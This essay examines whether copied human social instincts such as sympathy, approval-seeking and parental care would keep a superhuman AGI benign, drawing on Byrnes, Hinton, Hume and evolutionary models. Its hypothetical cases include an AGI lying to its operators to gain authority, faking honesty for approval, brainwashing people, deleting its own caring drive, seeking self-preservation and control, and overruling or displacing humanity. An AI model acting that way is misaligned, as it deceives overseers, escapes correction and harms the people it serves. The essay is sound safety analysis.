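# Whether human-derived social instincts stay benign in superhuman agents

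## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that could do the full range of things people do with their minds, from founding companies to inventing new fields of engineering. A brain-like AGI would be one that learns and chooses by the same broad methods as the human brain, including learning from reward. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who researches AI safety at Astera, has worked for years on how to make such a system safe. His series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) treats this as an unsolved technical problem.

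One answer he takes seriously is to copy the innate drives behind people's compassion and their wish for approval. Those drives lead many people, much of the time, to treat one another decently, and perhaps an AGI with similar drives would treat humans decently too. But the human drives evolved in small groups of people with roughly equal power, and an AGI might become far stronger and faster than any person and able to rewrite itself. It is an open question whether the drives would still lead such an agent to care about humans.

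The question also concerns a different kind of AI from today's large language models. According to an essay on Byrnes's work in the magazine Asterisk, developers do not train language models the way he thinks the brain trains itself. The essay concedes that his picture of the brain has little to offer AI safety if language models turn out to be enough for general intelligence.

### Drives and values

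Brains and many AI systems learn by reinforcement. A signal marks what just happened as good or bad, and the learner becomes more or less inclined to do similar things again. The reward function produces this signal. In an AI program, it is code that the programmers can write however they like. Byrnes argues in *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2026) that the human reward function centres on the hypothalamus and brainstem, small structures deep in the brain, and that every human desire, including the desire for justice, comes from it directly or indirectly.

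An innate drive is a circuit in those structures that produces reward or its opposite. Hunger involves one. Byrnes stresses in *Social drives 1* (2025) that reward is a signal inside the head. Eating cheese triggers reward signals in a hungry mouse, but the cheese itself is not a reward. A learned value, which Byrnes calls a "desire", is by contrast a concept that the brain has built from experience and that now seems good in itself because it was active just before a reward arrived. His examples include world peace and a nap.

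The *Asterisk* essay illustrates how drives and values fit together with a hypothetical example of feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of an admired scientist. Innate circuitry generates the bad feeling but contains no concept of a scientist or of respect. Those concepts are in the part of the brain that learns during life, mostly the cortex. On Byrnes's account, a set of predictors connects the two parts. Each predictor learns which thoughts tend to come before a particular innate reaction, and eventually the thought alone can trigger it.

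An AGI's designers can write a drive into its reward function, but a value such as honesty has to develop from the drives and the agent's experience. In Byrnes's model, the agent never stops learning, and a desire lasts only while it matches some real pattern in what the reward function rewards. An agent could therefore sincerely value honesty in its first year and lose that value by its tenth, without anyone intending the change.

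### Two routes to a safe agent

Byrnes describes two broad routes to a safe brain-like AGI. In one, which he calls "controlled AGI", the designers decide what the system should be trying to do and then build it to try to do that, by choosing the reward function carefully, inspecting the system's internal workings, or using some other technique. The goal could be as narrow as designing a better solar cell without catastrophic side effects, or as broad as working out what people most deeply value and putting it into effect.

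Designers on the "social-instinct AGI" route would work out how the innate drives behind human social and moral feeling operate, edit them (for example, to remove a lust for power or a teenager's urge to rebel), and put the edited drives into the reward function. The agent would then form its own values instead of starting from a chosen goal. The designers could not predict exactly what it would end up wanting, so any confidence they had would come from understanding how its desires formed.

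Social instincts have made plenty of people generous, whereas nature contains no example of a "controlled AGI". *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) presents the hope for human-like AGIs as a dilemma. If humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AGIs should be able to as well; if humans cannot, the future goes badly whatever anyone builds. The argument depends heavily on what counts as "sufficiently" human-like. Byrnes warns against slavish copying and says that his ideas badly need scrutiny, although by 2026 he had become much more pessimistic about controlled AGI than about this approach.

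A team could combine the controlled and social-instinct routes. Designers who had specified a goal might add social instincts as a safeguard against wildly unexpected behaviour, and designers of a social-instinct AGI would surely want the tools of the controlled route while finding the AGI's faults.

### Four social drives

Byrnes thinks one mechanism underlies much of human social feeling, and he names four drives, one for each situation in which it operates. The situations differ in whether we regard the other person as a friend or an enemy, and whether that person is thinking about us.

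Sympathy Reward makes a friend's pleasure feel good and a friend's distress feel bad, so a man's day improves when he hears that his sister got the job she wanted. Approval Reward makes it feel good when someone we like or admire thinks well of us, as when a junior cook sees the head chef taste her sauce and smile. Both reverse for enemies. Schadenfreude Reward makes it pleasant to see a hated rival's car fail to start, and Provocation Reward makes it satisfying to needle that rival until he loses his temper. Byrnes thinks designers can and should leave these two hostile drives out of an AGI.

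*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) calls the mechanism the "compassion / spite circuit". Roughly, innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking trigger a signal that means "I am thinking of another person". Attention then withdraws from one's own bodily feelings for a fraction of a second, so any feeling-related concept still active in the cortex belongs to the other person. One of the predictors has learned from one's own past which of these concepts go with pleasure and which with displeasure, and it applies the same associations to the other person's apparent feeling. A "friend or enemy" setting determines whether the result is reward or punishment. Bodily arousal scales that result, which is why a boss's mood can matter more than a neighbour's even if both count as friends.

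On this account, Approval Reward needs no additional mechanism. The detectors respond strongly when someone makes eye contact, turns to face us, or walks up and says hello, and at those moments the other person is reliably thinking about us. Byrnes's *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025) therefore describes Approval Reward as strongest in meetings where two people are attending to each other. Thoughts can also trigger it, as when someone sitting alone realises that a puzzling remark from an hour ago was a compliment. Imagining an admired person's good opinion works too, and Byrnes uses this to explain pride in self-image, the satisfaction of being a certain kind of person, which can guide conduct when nobody is watching.

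All of this is a hypothesis, and nobody has identified the brain circuits it proposes. Byrnes is sure that brains have innate detectors for members of their own species, but he calls his account of particular social drives much more speculative and "oversimplified at best". He does not know where the neurons that would register friend and enemy are, though he guesses the medial hypothalamus. Some related evidence is encouraging. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* cites rodent studies in which groups of hypothalamic neurons orchestrate innate social reactions, though Byrnes still hopes somebody will find the equivalent for the wish to be liked. Rats will also free a trapped rat, but only in situations where they feel friendly towards it. A compassion circuit would explain this, but simpler explanations fit equally well. Byrnes allows that a rat might just find another rat's contented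 squeak rewarding. According to the *Asterisk* essay, which is sympathetic to him, testing the details would probably take very large brain-mapping projects and many years.

Even if he were wrong about the circuit, the four names would still refer to recognisable patterns in what people find rewarding, so evidence about human compassion and vanity would still be relevant to the question. The error would be a bigger problem for the engineering, since nobody can copy a mechanism they have misdescribed.

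### What a drive evolved for, and what its owner wants

A simple argument suggests that a superhuman agent would have no reason to be kind to humans. In this account, kindness evolved because it benefited those who showed it, since members of a small band could return help and punish cheating. A superhuman agent would not need human help or fear human punishment.

The argument confuses why a drive spread through a population with what the drive makes its owner want now. As the *Asterisk* essay explains, rewards for survival or reproduction themselves would come too late to teach an animal anything, so brains give intermediate rewards for warmth, food, play and company. A child plays because playing is fun. Children evolved to find it fun because it builds skills that will be useful years later, but the child is not playing to get those skills. In *The Evolution and Cultivation of Compassion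 for the Dark Side*, a Scientific American interview, the psychologist Paul Gilbert traces caring to the advantage of investing in one's own young, and says its mechanisms later came to serve friendships and even the care of strangers in the helping professions. A nurse who sits with a frightened patient gains no particular reproductive advantage from it. She does it because she wants him to be less frightened. If an AGI wanted that as directly, it would not have a reason to stop merely because helping no longer benefited it.

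But evolutionary history still matters. Byrnes gives the example of an innate spider detector. It evolved to detect venomous spiders, but it responds to a crude pattern of shape and movement, so it fires at centipedes and harmless spiders and misses a venomous spider that looks odd and sits still. Social drives could go wrong in the same way, working well under the conditions that shaped them and misfiring elsewhere. Knowing what a drive evolved for therefore shows where it is untested, though not what an AGI would want.

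Some present motives, such as the fear of getting caught, depend on other people's power. Two people may both tell the truth, one because she would hate to be a liar and the other because he fears being found out. A change in the balance of power threatens his honesty much more directly than hers.

### What "benign" demands

An agent could leave every human alive and still give them a dreadful future. Byrnes describes an AGI with a strong, unbalanced Sympathy Reward, which would want people to feel pleasure and not distress. It might achieve this by strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips. Ordinary sympathy already pushes gently in that direction. In *Social drives 1*, he gives the example of slipping a magical antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink against their wishes. Most people would refuse to do it, but their concern for the person would still pull them toward it.

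So survival is too low a standard. A benign agent is one that reliably cares about humans and respects their choices. Requiring care excludes an agent that leaves people alone only because harming them is not worth the trouble, since that calculation could change at any time. Requiring respect for choices excludes the heroin drips. Byrnes hopes for much the same thing, a future in which people who want to go on living normal lives can do so, and so can people who want to turn themselves into something radically new. "Reliably" has to cover times when no one is watching, when no one could retaliate, and when the agent has changed a good deal since its designers last understood it.

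Care and respect can conflict, as when a friend is drinking too much. The definition requires the agent to keep giving weight to both, as a good friend does, but does not settle which should prevail.

Some writers on AI safety use a less demanding standard. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motives need not be especially human-like, so long as they lead to safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, meaning those that give it some option to go rogue. This is a reasonable aim for a system that people still supervise. But an agent could meet the standard without caring about anyone, so the standard leaves open how the agent would treat people if it held power over them.

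### The easy argument and the hard one

The agent would differ from any person in four ways that could affect its conduct. The most obvious is power. Byrnes assumes that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, could push humanity aside if it wanted to, after which nobody could stop or punish it. The second is speed. He imagines AGIs thinking a hundred times faster than he does, which would give each one more than three months of thinking per day. Third, the agent could modify itself, because code is easier to edit than a brain, so a preference it happened to hold early on might become permanent. Fourth, it would have no equal among the humans it dealt with, whereas a person grows up in a human body, among friends, rivals and elders whose opinions matter partly because they are the same kind of creature.

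In machine learning, a distribution shift is a change from the conditions in which a habit or drive formed to different conditions. A superhuman agent with human-derived social instincts would face several such shifts at once.

They matter because of what a safety argument would have to prove. Byrnes distinguishes an easy kind of argument from a hard kind. The easy kind says that the AGI lies within the human range in every respect, so that everything people know about human behaviour applies to it. Given that premise, nobody would have to understand how the drives work at all. One could simply look at how people with similar drives have behaved. (Even then the result would be no better than human, and the human range includes some appalling people.)

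The premise would be false even without the four differences. Byrnes doubts that neuroscientists will completely recover the circuits of the hypothalamus and brainstem. He suggests that a more realistic hope is to understand the 20 per cent or so of the circuitry that accounts for 80 per cent of social behaviour. Deliberate editing, even if well meant, also takes the agent outside the human range, because no ordinary person combines full-strength compassion with no capacity for spite. The effect of intelligence is also unknown. Byrnes sees no obvious link between cleverness and goodness in people. He offers the mathematician Emmy Noether as an example of someone brilliant and good, and William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, as someone brilliant but not good. Even a strong correlation among humans would be weak evidence about a machine with ten times as many simulated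 neurons as a human skull could hold.

A good upbringing may not be enough to bring the agent back within the human range. People have tried raising chimpanzees and wolves in loving households, and some of those experiments ended in terrible injuries. Affection shapes a child because the child already has drives that respond to it. If the agent had suitable drives, upbringing would matter, and Byrnes guesses that raising it in a loving family would probably give it the experience it needs. But parents often shape a child's conduct at home, then find that the child has grown into an adult with different habits that suit them better. A brain-like AGI would also keep learning after its designers had lost control of what it learned from.

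That leaves the hard argument, which needs a theory of how innate drives and experience combine to produce human moral values. The theory must be detailed enough for designers to tell which feature of the drives or upbringing has which effect, and why. They could then work out what would happen in an agent unlike any person, and choose its drives and experience accordingly. Byrnes compares the missing theory to a whole textbook that no one has written. He expects that inspecting the agent's internal workings and testing it in a closed environment would add some evidence, but doubts that this would be enough without the theory.

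Evidence about people is still useful in the hard argument, but only if it identifies the cause of the behavior. Suppose that power tends to make people callous. If this happens because powerful people no longer need anyone's help, the finding is strong evidence that a superhuman agent would become callous too, since it would need less help than any human ruler. But if the cause is fear of rivals, an agent with no rivals might not become callous at all.

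## The case that inherited care would survive great power

Optimists about social-instinct AGI need to find kindness whose cause would still operate in an agent that neither feared nor needed anyone. The best-known candidate is parents' care for small infants, and another is the pride people take in keeping to a standard when nobody is looking. The most general argument for optimism, though, starts from the fact that human beings exist and sometimes do well.

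### The existence argument

Byrnes's dilemma is that either humans can bring about a good future or everyone is lost anyway. It assumes that people acting on ordinary human motives could bring about that future, and that an agent sufficiently like them could do the same.

The premise that people could bring about a good future is hard to reject, even for someone who thinks human motives are too poor for that and prefers a controlled AGI with a carefully chosen goal. People would have to choose that goal and build the machine, so if it succeeded, humans would still have brought about a good future.

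The premise about resemblance is much weaker, and its strength depends on what "sufficiently" covers. If it covers only the innate drives, a superhuman agent could qualify, but Byrnes himself, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, declines to assume that those drives would produce the same conduct without a human body, culture and pace of life. If it also covers those conditions, the premise is almost certain, but no superhuman agent would qualify.

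It also matters which humans the agent should resemble, because humanity's moral achievements are mostly the work of large groups. The abolition of slavery took generations of people arguing with one another, and many slaveholders died unpersuaded. A superhuman agent in sole charge would have no opponents or successors. Large numbers of people can correct one another's mistakes over a century, but this is poor evidence that any one of them would correct their own if put in charge of everything.

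Byrnes mostly considers a single dominant agent, which he thinks would have an advantage over human culture. Culture drifts because nobody is steering it, whereas one agent with foresight could notice that its small daily choices were adding up to something it would hate. This is a fair point about the agent's ability to avoid drift, but the agent would stay benign only if it hated the right things.

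So the existence argument does not establish how likely an AGI with copied drives is to turn out well. It is more useful for testing pessimistic arguments, some of which would wrongly predict that humans are ruthless too. One of these arguments is about consequentialist desires, which are desires about how the world turns out and so give an agent reason to use any means that work. If an AGI wants people to feel pleasure and also wants to follow social norms, a pessimist may predict that it will eventually get round the norms to give people more pleasure, perhaps by slowly changing them. Byrnes points out that people have both kinds of desire, and that normal people would not force anyone into an "experience machine", an imaginary device that gives its occupant a lifetime of pleasant illusions. Anyone who thinks this mixture of desires must lead to ruthlessness has to explain why it has not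 done so in normal people.

The pessimist in Byrnes's imagined debate answers that the human mixture of desires may yet collapse over centuries, as cultures drift towards whatever feels good. Human history is too short to settle that, but it counts against the idea that such a mixture is bound to collapse quickly.

### A mother and her baby

A mother gets out of bed for her crying newborn even though it cannot repay her, punish her or leave her. This example is useful because most human kindness is between people who can help or hurt one another, and that kindness cannot show by itself how great power affects people's care for others. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks the relationship between mother and baby is the one to copy in AI.

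Geoffrey Hinton proposed giving AI "maternal instincts" in August 2025 at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. According to *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, by the CNN reporter Matt Egan, Hinton argued that any smart AI agent will soon acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, so attempts to keep it submissive will fail. He wanted developers to build in maternal instincts instead, so that the system would still care about people once it was more intelligent than they were. He said a mother and her baby are "the only model we have" of a more intelligent thing under the control of a less intelligent one. He admitted that he did not know how to build in such instincts technically.

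"Control" is too strong a word for a baby's influence on its mother. The baby affects only some of her decisions, and only because she already cares about its distress. It has no say in where the family lives or whether she has another child. But Hinton's main point doesn't depend on the word, because the mother looks after the baby even though it has no power over her in the ordinary sense.

Hinton has repeated the proposal through 2026 without claiming to know how to carry it out. In February a Canadian senator asked him how a government might foster maternal instincts in AI. "We don't even know if it is possible," he replied, according to the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology's *Evidence* (2026). He asked for much more research and mentioned that Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, had a quite different suggestion. At a conference in Toronto that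 spring, he said that people need to make AIs care more about humans than about themselves. He thought only these caring AIs could protect people from rogue ones. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* quotes him as calling the idea "the best I can do here, so far".

An agent able to rewrite its own code might delete its caring instinct, but Hinton said in Las Vegas that most superintelligent mothers would not want to, "because they don't want us to die". He explained his reasoning in October 2026 at Starmus, a science festival in Tenerife. ABC Color's Spanish-language article *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports his argument that a mother may wish she could sleep while her baby cries, but would refuse to give up the instinct that wakes her because she knows the baby would suffer. Hinton wants designers to give an AI the same attitude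 to its own concern for people.

This reasoning is sensible, since the mother judges the change by what she cares about now, and by that standard it is bad. But the reasoning covers only changes that an agent makes on purpose and understands, and Hinton himself said "most", not all.

### How good a model are parents?

Some of the criticism concerns the metaphor. Boran (2026), in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, calls it sexist, whatever Hinton intended, because it treats care as feminine and self-sacrifice as natural to women. She favors governance and accountability instead. Rogelberg (2025), in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*, had made the problem worse by describing the proposal as a plan to give AI the qualities of "traditional femininity", a phrase that does not appear in Hinton's quoted remarks. The complaint is fair, but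 fathers and adoptive parents also care for children, and the proposal does not depend on the word "maternal".

Boran also relays a more serious objection from the philosopher Paul Thagard, that human maternal care involves chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. A machine could at best simulate caring, and the simulation might stop when the incentives changed. That is a good reason to distrust an AI that has merely learned to talk like a loving parent. Sympathy Reward, however, is meant to make the agent want a person's distress to end. It is hard to say whether a reward signal could replace oxytocin, a hormone that rises during birth and nursing, until we know exactly what oxytocin does.

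The evidence about parents raises further doubts, the first being that their care is selective. A ewe learns the smell of her own lamb soon after birth and butts strange lambs away, even when they are hungry. Human parents are more generous, but they will pay for one child's violin lessons while other people's children go without food, and few think this makes them terrible people. Many devoted mothers also deny rights to chickens. According to ABC Color, Hinton told his Tenerife audience that people do this because they think they are cleverer.

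The best reply is that parental care follows cues, and people can change those cues. A shepherd can often get a bereaved ewe to accept an orphan by dressing it in her dead lamb's skin. Adoptive parents love unrelated children. AI designers would have more control over the cues than the shepherd does, and Byrnes expects that ordinary machine-learning detectors for faces and speech could serve the same function as people's innate ones.

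That addresses whom the agent would love, but not the favouritism. A parent's love for a baby includes putting it ahead of other babies. An agent with eight billion people to care for, many of them in conflict with one another, would have to love them all without favouring any. Hinton's argument requires love that is as strong as a parent's but impartial, and parents are a poor example of that.

Parents' care also depends on their circumstances. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy argued in *Mother Nature* (1999) that human mothers do not commit automatically to every baby they bear. How much a mother invests depends on her prospects, the baby's condition and the help she can expect from other people, and when these are bad enough some mothers neglect or abandon a newborn. The journalist Maggie Harrison Dupré makes a related point against Hinton in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save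 Humanity*, writing that many women feel no immediate connection with their infant and that the bond often has to develop over time.

A slow start is not a serious problem for the optimists, because in Byrnes's model every drive needs experience before it produces a desire. Hrdy's findings are a bigger problem. The optimists can reply that the mothers she described were short of food, help or time, and that a superhuman agent might seldom be short of anything. Keeping humans comfortable would presumably take very little of its resources. But an agent that had to compete with other AIs for energy and computing power might still run short.

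It would help to know why hardship weakens care. Evolution may have built a condition into the drive to care, so that it weakens when prospects are poor. Designers could then leave that condition out. Alternatively, the drive may stay constant while hunger and exhaustion outweigh it. In that case there is no condition to leave out, because any agent with several desires will sometimes sacrifice one to another.

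Parents and children also disagree about how much care is enough, and the biologist Robert Trivers explained why in *Parent-Offspring Conflict* (1974). Suppose that another month of nursing would benefit a baby by *B* and harm its mother's other children, born or unborn, by *C*. The mother is equally related to all her children, so natural selection favours nursing for as long as *B* is greater than *C*. The baby is twice as closely related to itself as to a full sibling, so a loss to the sibling counts only half as much, and selection favours a baby that goes on demanding milk until *C* reaches 2*B*. When *C* is between *B* and 2*B*, selection favours a baby that screams for milk and a mother who refuses it. If the siblings share only one parent, the upper limit rises to 4*B*.

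Evolution produces mothers who ration their care, which is less than Hinton asked for in Toronto when he wanted AIs to care more about people than about themselves. An optimist can answer that mothers in Trivers's model ration care because they have other offspring, whereas an AGI would have no genes to spread and nobody would have to write a fondness for its own copies into the reward function. This is a good answer to Trivers, but an AGI will probably have other projects, and designers would have to decide how much its care for people should weigh against them, which the word "maternal" does not specify.

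In Las Vegas, Hinton mentioned that mothers feel social pressure to care for their babies as well as an instinct to. This is a problem for his argument, because humans could not put pressure on an agent that had outgrown them. If social pressure explains much of the care that looks instinctive, motherhood loses most of its value as a model for such an agent. Dupré notes that social pressure runs through nearly every part of human life, which makes its share in mothering harder to measure.

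Social pressure cannot fully explain parental care. A mother rat carries stray pups back to the nest without it, and human parents do a great deal for their children at night that nobody else will ever hear about. Pressure may matter most when a parent is exhausted or reluctant. Hrdy found care most fragile in those same cases, and a safety argument has to cover them. Hinton's caring AIs might put pressure on one another, but only if most of them already cared.

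Even if designers solved all of this and built a tireless, impartial and devoted parent, it would still overrule its children. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and an old friend of Hinton's, told CNN that he had framed the problem wrongly, and Egan reports that she wants AI that preserves "human dignity and human agency". A good parent doesn't let a three-year-old decide whether to run into the road. If humans are the babies, an AGI could use the same reasoning to take most decisions out of their hands for their own good. Such an agent would care about people without respecting their choices, and so would not be benign.

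The natural reply is that good parents want their children to grow up. They overrule a toddler partly so that she can one day run her own life, and they gradually let her make more of her own decisions. Hinton seems to have something like this in mind. BetaKit reports that one of his Toronto slides described the maternal AI as wanting people "to realize their full but rather limited potential". But because that potential is limited, humans would never catch up with a superhuman agent as a child catches up with her parents, so the agent would always have an excuse to overrule them.

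Grown children who look after a frail parent may be a better model. A daughter caring for her mother is the stronger of the two and will remain so, but if she is decent, she still asks her mother where she wants to live. She asks because she respects her mother's wishes, and perhaps because she would be ashamed to be someone who didn't. Concern for her mother's comfort alone would not explain this, since she might make her mother more comfortable by deciding without asking.

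### Pride that needs no audience

In Byrnes's scheme, respect for other people's preferences comes largely from Approval Reward and from the pride in self-image that grows out of it. Approval Reward seems at first like a terrible thing to give a powerful agent, because an agent that wants admiration can earn it, fake it or change the people who give it. Humans mostly earn or fake it, because changing other people is difficult. If it were easy, according to *Notes on technical alignment*, a superintelligence that wanted human admiration could brainwash people into adoring fans, then alter their brains so that they could feel more adulation than any brain can feel today.

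But people also want to look good to those who cannot see them. Byrnes gives the examples of someone who cares how they would appear to a cartoon character and someone who cares how they would appear to Jesus. A boy who has broken a window might own up to it because his favourite fictional hero would have. Because the hero does not exist, he cannot thank the boy, and it would make no sense for the boy to plot to win him over. The religious case is less clear-cut, since many believers do expect a reward from Jesus, but they cannot drug him or feed him false reports either.

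Imagined approval can be rewarding too, so it can affect how an agent judges a plan while still considering it. Suppose an AGI thinks of lying to its operators to get more authority, which it would use to do good. If it wants their approval later, it has to consider whether the lie will succeed. If it wants to be the sort of agent its hero would admire, it pictures the hero watching it lie, and the plan looks shabby even if it would succeed. Greater power would make the lie more likely to succeed, but the agent would still picture its hero disapproving.

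The optimists' best answer to the worry about power is that the agent would answer to an imaginary audience, so its good behavior would not depend on a real audience that its power could corrupt. Even if it could manipulate any real audience, it would gain nothing by manipulating an imaginary one.

Byrnes himself raises the objection that some people write themselves into fan fiction and have their hero compliment them. He dismisses this as very uncommon, which seems too quick. The hero's opinion exists only in the admirer's head, so nobody can brainwash the hero, but the admirer can quietly revise that opinion, even without writing fiction. A man in a dispute over a fence may become quite sure that Jesus would have taken his side, and a superhuman agent could invent far better excuses than he can. An agent that took pride in its honesty ought to dislike fooling itself as well, which would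 give it some protection, though nobody knows how much.

A deeper problem is that people can take pride in almost anything, and Byrnes mentions encyclopedic knowledge of Disney princesses. Soldiers and gangsters have prided themselves on having no pity, and some of them presumably had none even when no one was watching. Pride that needs no audience may well survive great power, but whether it keeps an agent benign depends on what the agent takes pride in.

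To explain how designers might get the standard right, Byrnes describes two ways a man called Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur. In the "person-first" route, the people Bob admires all love wine, so he takes it up and enjoys their good opinion. In the "desire-first" route, Bob loves the taste, then warms to other people who love wine, comes to admire them, and feels proud to be the kind of man they would approve of.

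With the person-first route, designers could choose whom the AGI admires, but the likely result is an ordinary status-seeker that will lie and cheat for that person's good opinion. Suppose they choose Hugh. The AGI may not be showing honesty or integrity every time Hugh approves of it, so it is likely to end up wanting his approval rather than those qualities. Byrnes also suspects that seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest, because how the AGI comes across affects Hugh's reaction immediately.

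Byrnes therefore prefers the desire-first route. Designers would give the AGI a strong innate dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding things. It might then come to take pride in being truthful and clear with others, by the same steps as Bob. Byrnes thinks his own scruples about honesty developed this way, though he is still unsure about parts of the mechanism. He concedes that someone who knew everything about algorithms but nothing about people would never have proposed such a roundabout scheme. His pessimist finds it terrifying to rely on anything so convoluted under conditions that no human has faced. His optimist is encouraged that studying people produced a possibly useful idea that no one would have had otherwise, which may be the most practical result of the existence argument.

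Byrnes thinks people can come to take pride in compassion in a similar way. Everyone learns from experience that it is good to have compassionate people around, so they come to admire compassion and feel proud of showing it. This seems less likely to happen in a superhuman agent, which would have little need for anyone's compassion and might never learn that lesson. Pride in understanding is less vulnerable to this problem, because even a very powerful agent would still want to understand things.

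Byrnes concludes that motives of this kind can survive extreme imbalances of power, but that this is "not automatic" and happens only in a certain kind of setup. Even in the right setup, an agent could be scrupulously honest with people without caring what happened to them. The care would have to come from Sympathy Reward or something like it.

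## The case that human decency depends on comparable power

Pessimists about social-instinct AGI suspect that people are decent mainly to those who can retaliate. A trader, for example, weighs goods honestly for customers who might check the weight, shop elsewhere, or warn their neighbors. An agent that needed nothing from humans, and that no human could stop, would have none of these reasons to be decent.

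The suspicion that decency depends on comparable power is very old. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon presents a common opinion about justice so that Socrates can refute it. According to this opinion, the best life is to wrong others and get away with it, and the worst is to be wronged without being able to retaliate. Most people cannot count on the best and dread the worst, so they agree on laws against wronging one another. On this view, justice is a compromise among people too weak to do without it, and anyone strong enough to refuse it would be mad to accept it.

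Glaucon illustrates this with the story of Gyges, a shepherd who finds a gold ring on a corpse in a chasm. When he turns the setting towards his palm, he becomes invisible. He arranges to go to court as a messenger, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon claims that if a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, they would end up behaving the same way.

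The story is no evidence that they would, because Glaucon simply asserts it. He then proposes a more useful test, which compares an unjust man whom everyone believes to be just with a just man whom everyone believes to be unjust until he dies. Honours and rewards could not explain the just man's conduct, so if he stayed just, he must have wanted to be. A superhuman agent would face a harder test than the ring, because a guard who bumped into the invisible Gyges could still have killed him.

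### Hume's weaker creatures

The philosopher David Hume imagined a case much closer to that of a superhuman agent. In section 3 of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he supposes that we live among creatures that can reason but are so weak in body and mind that they could "never, upon the highest provocation, make us feel the effects of their resentment". Hume thinks that humanity would require us to treat these creatures gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could have no rights or property. They would have to hand over whatever we wanted, and only our compassion would limit what we asked for.

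Hume reaches this conclusion because he thinks the rules of justice, such as respect for property, exist only because they are useful to the people who keep them. Two farmers of similar strength both gain by leaving each other's crops alone, but a farmer gains nothing from the same arrangement with creatures too weak ever to raid his fields. The philosopher Annette Baier points out in *Hume on Resentment* (1980) that these creatures are rational enough to obey orders, give up possessions and resent their position, yet they have no part in the conventions that create rights and get no benefit from them.

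If humans were the weaker creatures, they might receive care but not respect for their choices, and "benign" requires both. What Hume calls humanity covers care, but respect for people's choices is closer to what he calls justice, because it means treating some things as theirs to decide. An agent with the motives Hume describes might keep everyone fed and comfortable, then move a town when it wanted the land. Hume says people are already the stronger creatures in relation to animals, and many kind farmers treat their cattle this way.

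Compassion may also fail when power is very unequal. Hume writes that Europeans' great superiority over American Indians tempted them to imagine they were dealing with creatures too weak to resist, and that they threw off the restraints of humanity as well as those of justice. Greed and contempt may explain that cruelty better than inequality does, but compassion was supposed to survive the inequality, and in Hume's own example it often failed.

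Hume's argument is about what the strong would owe the weak, which does not settle how the strong would behave. A woman who promises her dying father that she will look after his dog usually does so, although after his death he cannot thank her or complain. Promising may exist because it is useful between people who can hold one another to account, but she is still motivated to keep her promise when her father can no longer hold her to it.

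### When cooperation pays

Evolutionary biologists have worked out more exactly when helping others benefits the helper. Suppose that an act of help leaves the helper worse off by *c* and the other party better off by a larger amount *b*. After each meeting, two individuals have a probability *w* of meeting again, so they can expect 1/(1 − *w*) meetings in all. One of them plays "tit for tat", helping at the first meeting and afterwards copying what the other did last time.

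A partner who always helps will gain *b* − *c* at every meeting, or (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) in total. A partner who never helps will gain *b* at the first meeting and nothing afterwards. Helping is therefore the better policy when

(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *b*, which simplifies to *w* > *c*/*b*.

If help costs 1 and is worth 4, it pays to help whenever the chance of meeting again is above one in four.

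Reputation can also sustain helping among people who will never meet twice. Suppose everyone helps strangers except those they know to be selfish, and the chance of knowing a given stranger's record is *q*. A helpful person gains *b* − *c* per round on average, where *b* is the benefit of being helped and *c* is what the helper gives up. A selfish person gives up nothing but gets help only from those who have not heard about him, which is worth *b*(1 − *q*) on average. Helping leaves a person better off than selfishness when *q* > *c*/*b*.

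It might seem that a superhuman agent would escape these conditions because it would never need to see anyone again. In fact *w* and *q* could both be close to 1, since the agent might deal with humanity for thousands of years and people would certainly remember how it had treated them. The term that fails is *b*, which for the agent is the value of the help it gets back. If that is less than the cost of helping humans, *c*/*b* is greater than 1, and no probability can be greater than 1. (A similar rule covers help between relatives, with the closeness of the relationship in place of *w*. Humans and an AGI would share no genes, so it offers nothing either.)

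An optimist could reply that *c* might be tiny as well, because a superhuman agent might give up so little by leaving people in peace that even a small return would make up for it. That is possible, but the return would give the agent a reason to do so only if it had no easier way to get the same thing. It could take what people had by force, or build machines that did their work better. In *Dominance in Humans*, Zeng, Cheng and Henrich use "leverage" for the hold that subordinates have over a dominant individual when they provide benefits it cannot force them to provide. A low-ranking ape, for example, can stop grooming a bully. Humans would have leverage over a superhuman agent only if they could supply something it wanted and could not seize or make for itself.

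If a superhuman agent wanted the cooperation of other AIs of similar strength, it would have a reason to protect its reputation among them. This would help humans only if those AIs cared how it treated humans.

### How foragers restrain bullies

Reciprocity explains why equals help one another, but not how people came to be roughly equal. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm, in *Interactions of Culture and Natural Selection in the Upper Paleolithic*, argues that people had to enforce their equality. Humans, chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas all form hierarchies and alliances, so he infers that their common ancestor did too. In the other apes, small alliances sometimes check a dominant individual, but among human foragers, whole bands united against anyone who tried to dominate the others.

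Boehm thinks weapons helped make this possible, because a weaker man with a spear could kill a stronger one from a distance. Language helped too. Many offences have only one witness, so victims had to be able to tell the others what had happened, and the band had to be able to discuss it. The band also had to be nearly unanimous, since an offender's friends might otherwise defend him and start a worse fight. The punishments ranged from criticism and ostracism to expulsion and execution.

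Boehm (1993), in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, describes egalitarian foraging societies as ones in which followers dominate their leaders. In his view, foragers are as inclined to hierarchy as people who live under chiefs or kings, and they look naturally equal only because the rank and file are firmly in charge. He suspects that bullying was the first behaviour that human groups treated as a moral offence, and that they later used the same methods against theft, lying and cheating. If he is right, morality began as a way for the many to control the strong, so it is worrying to rely on it in an agent that the many could not control.

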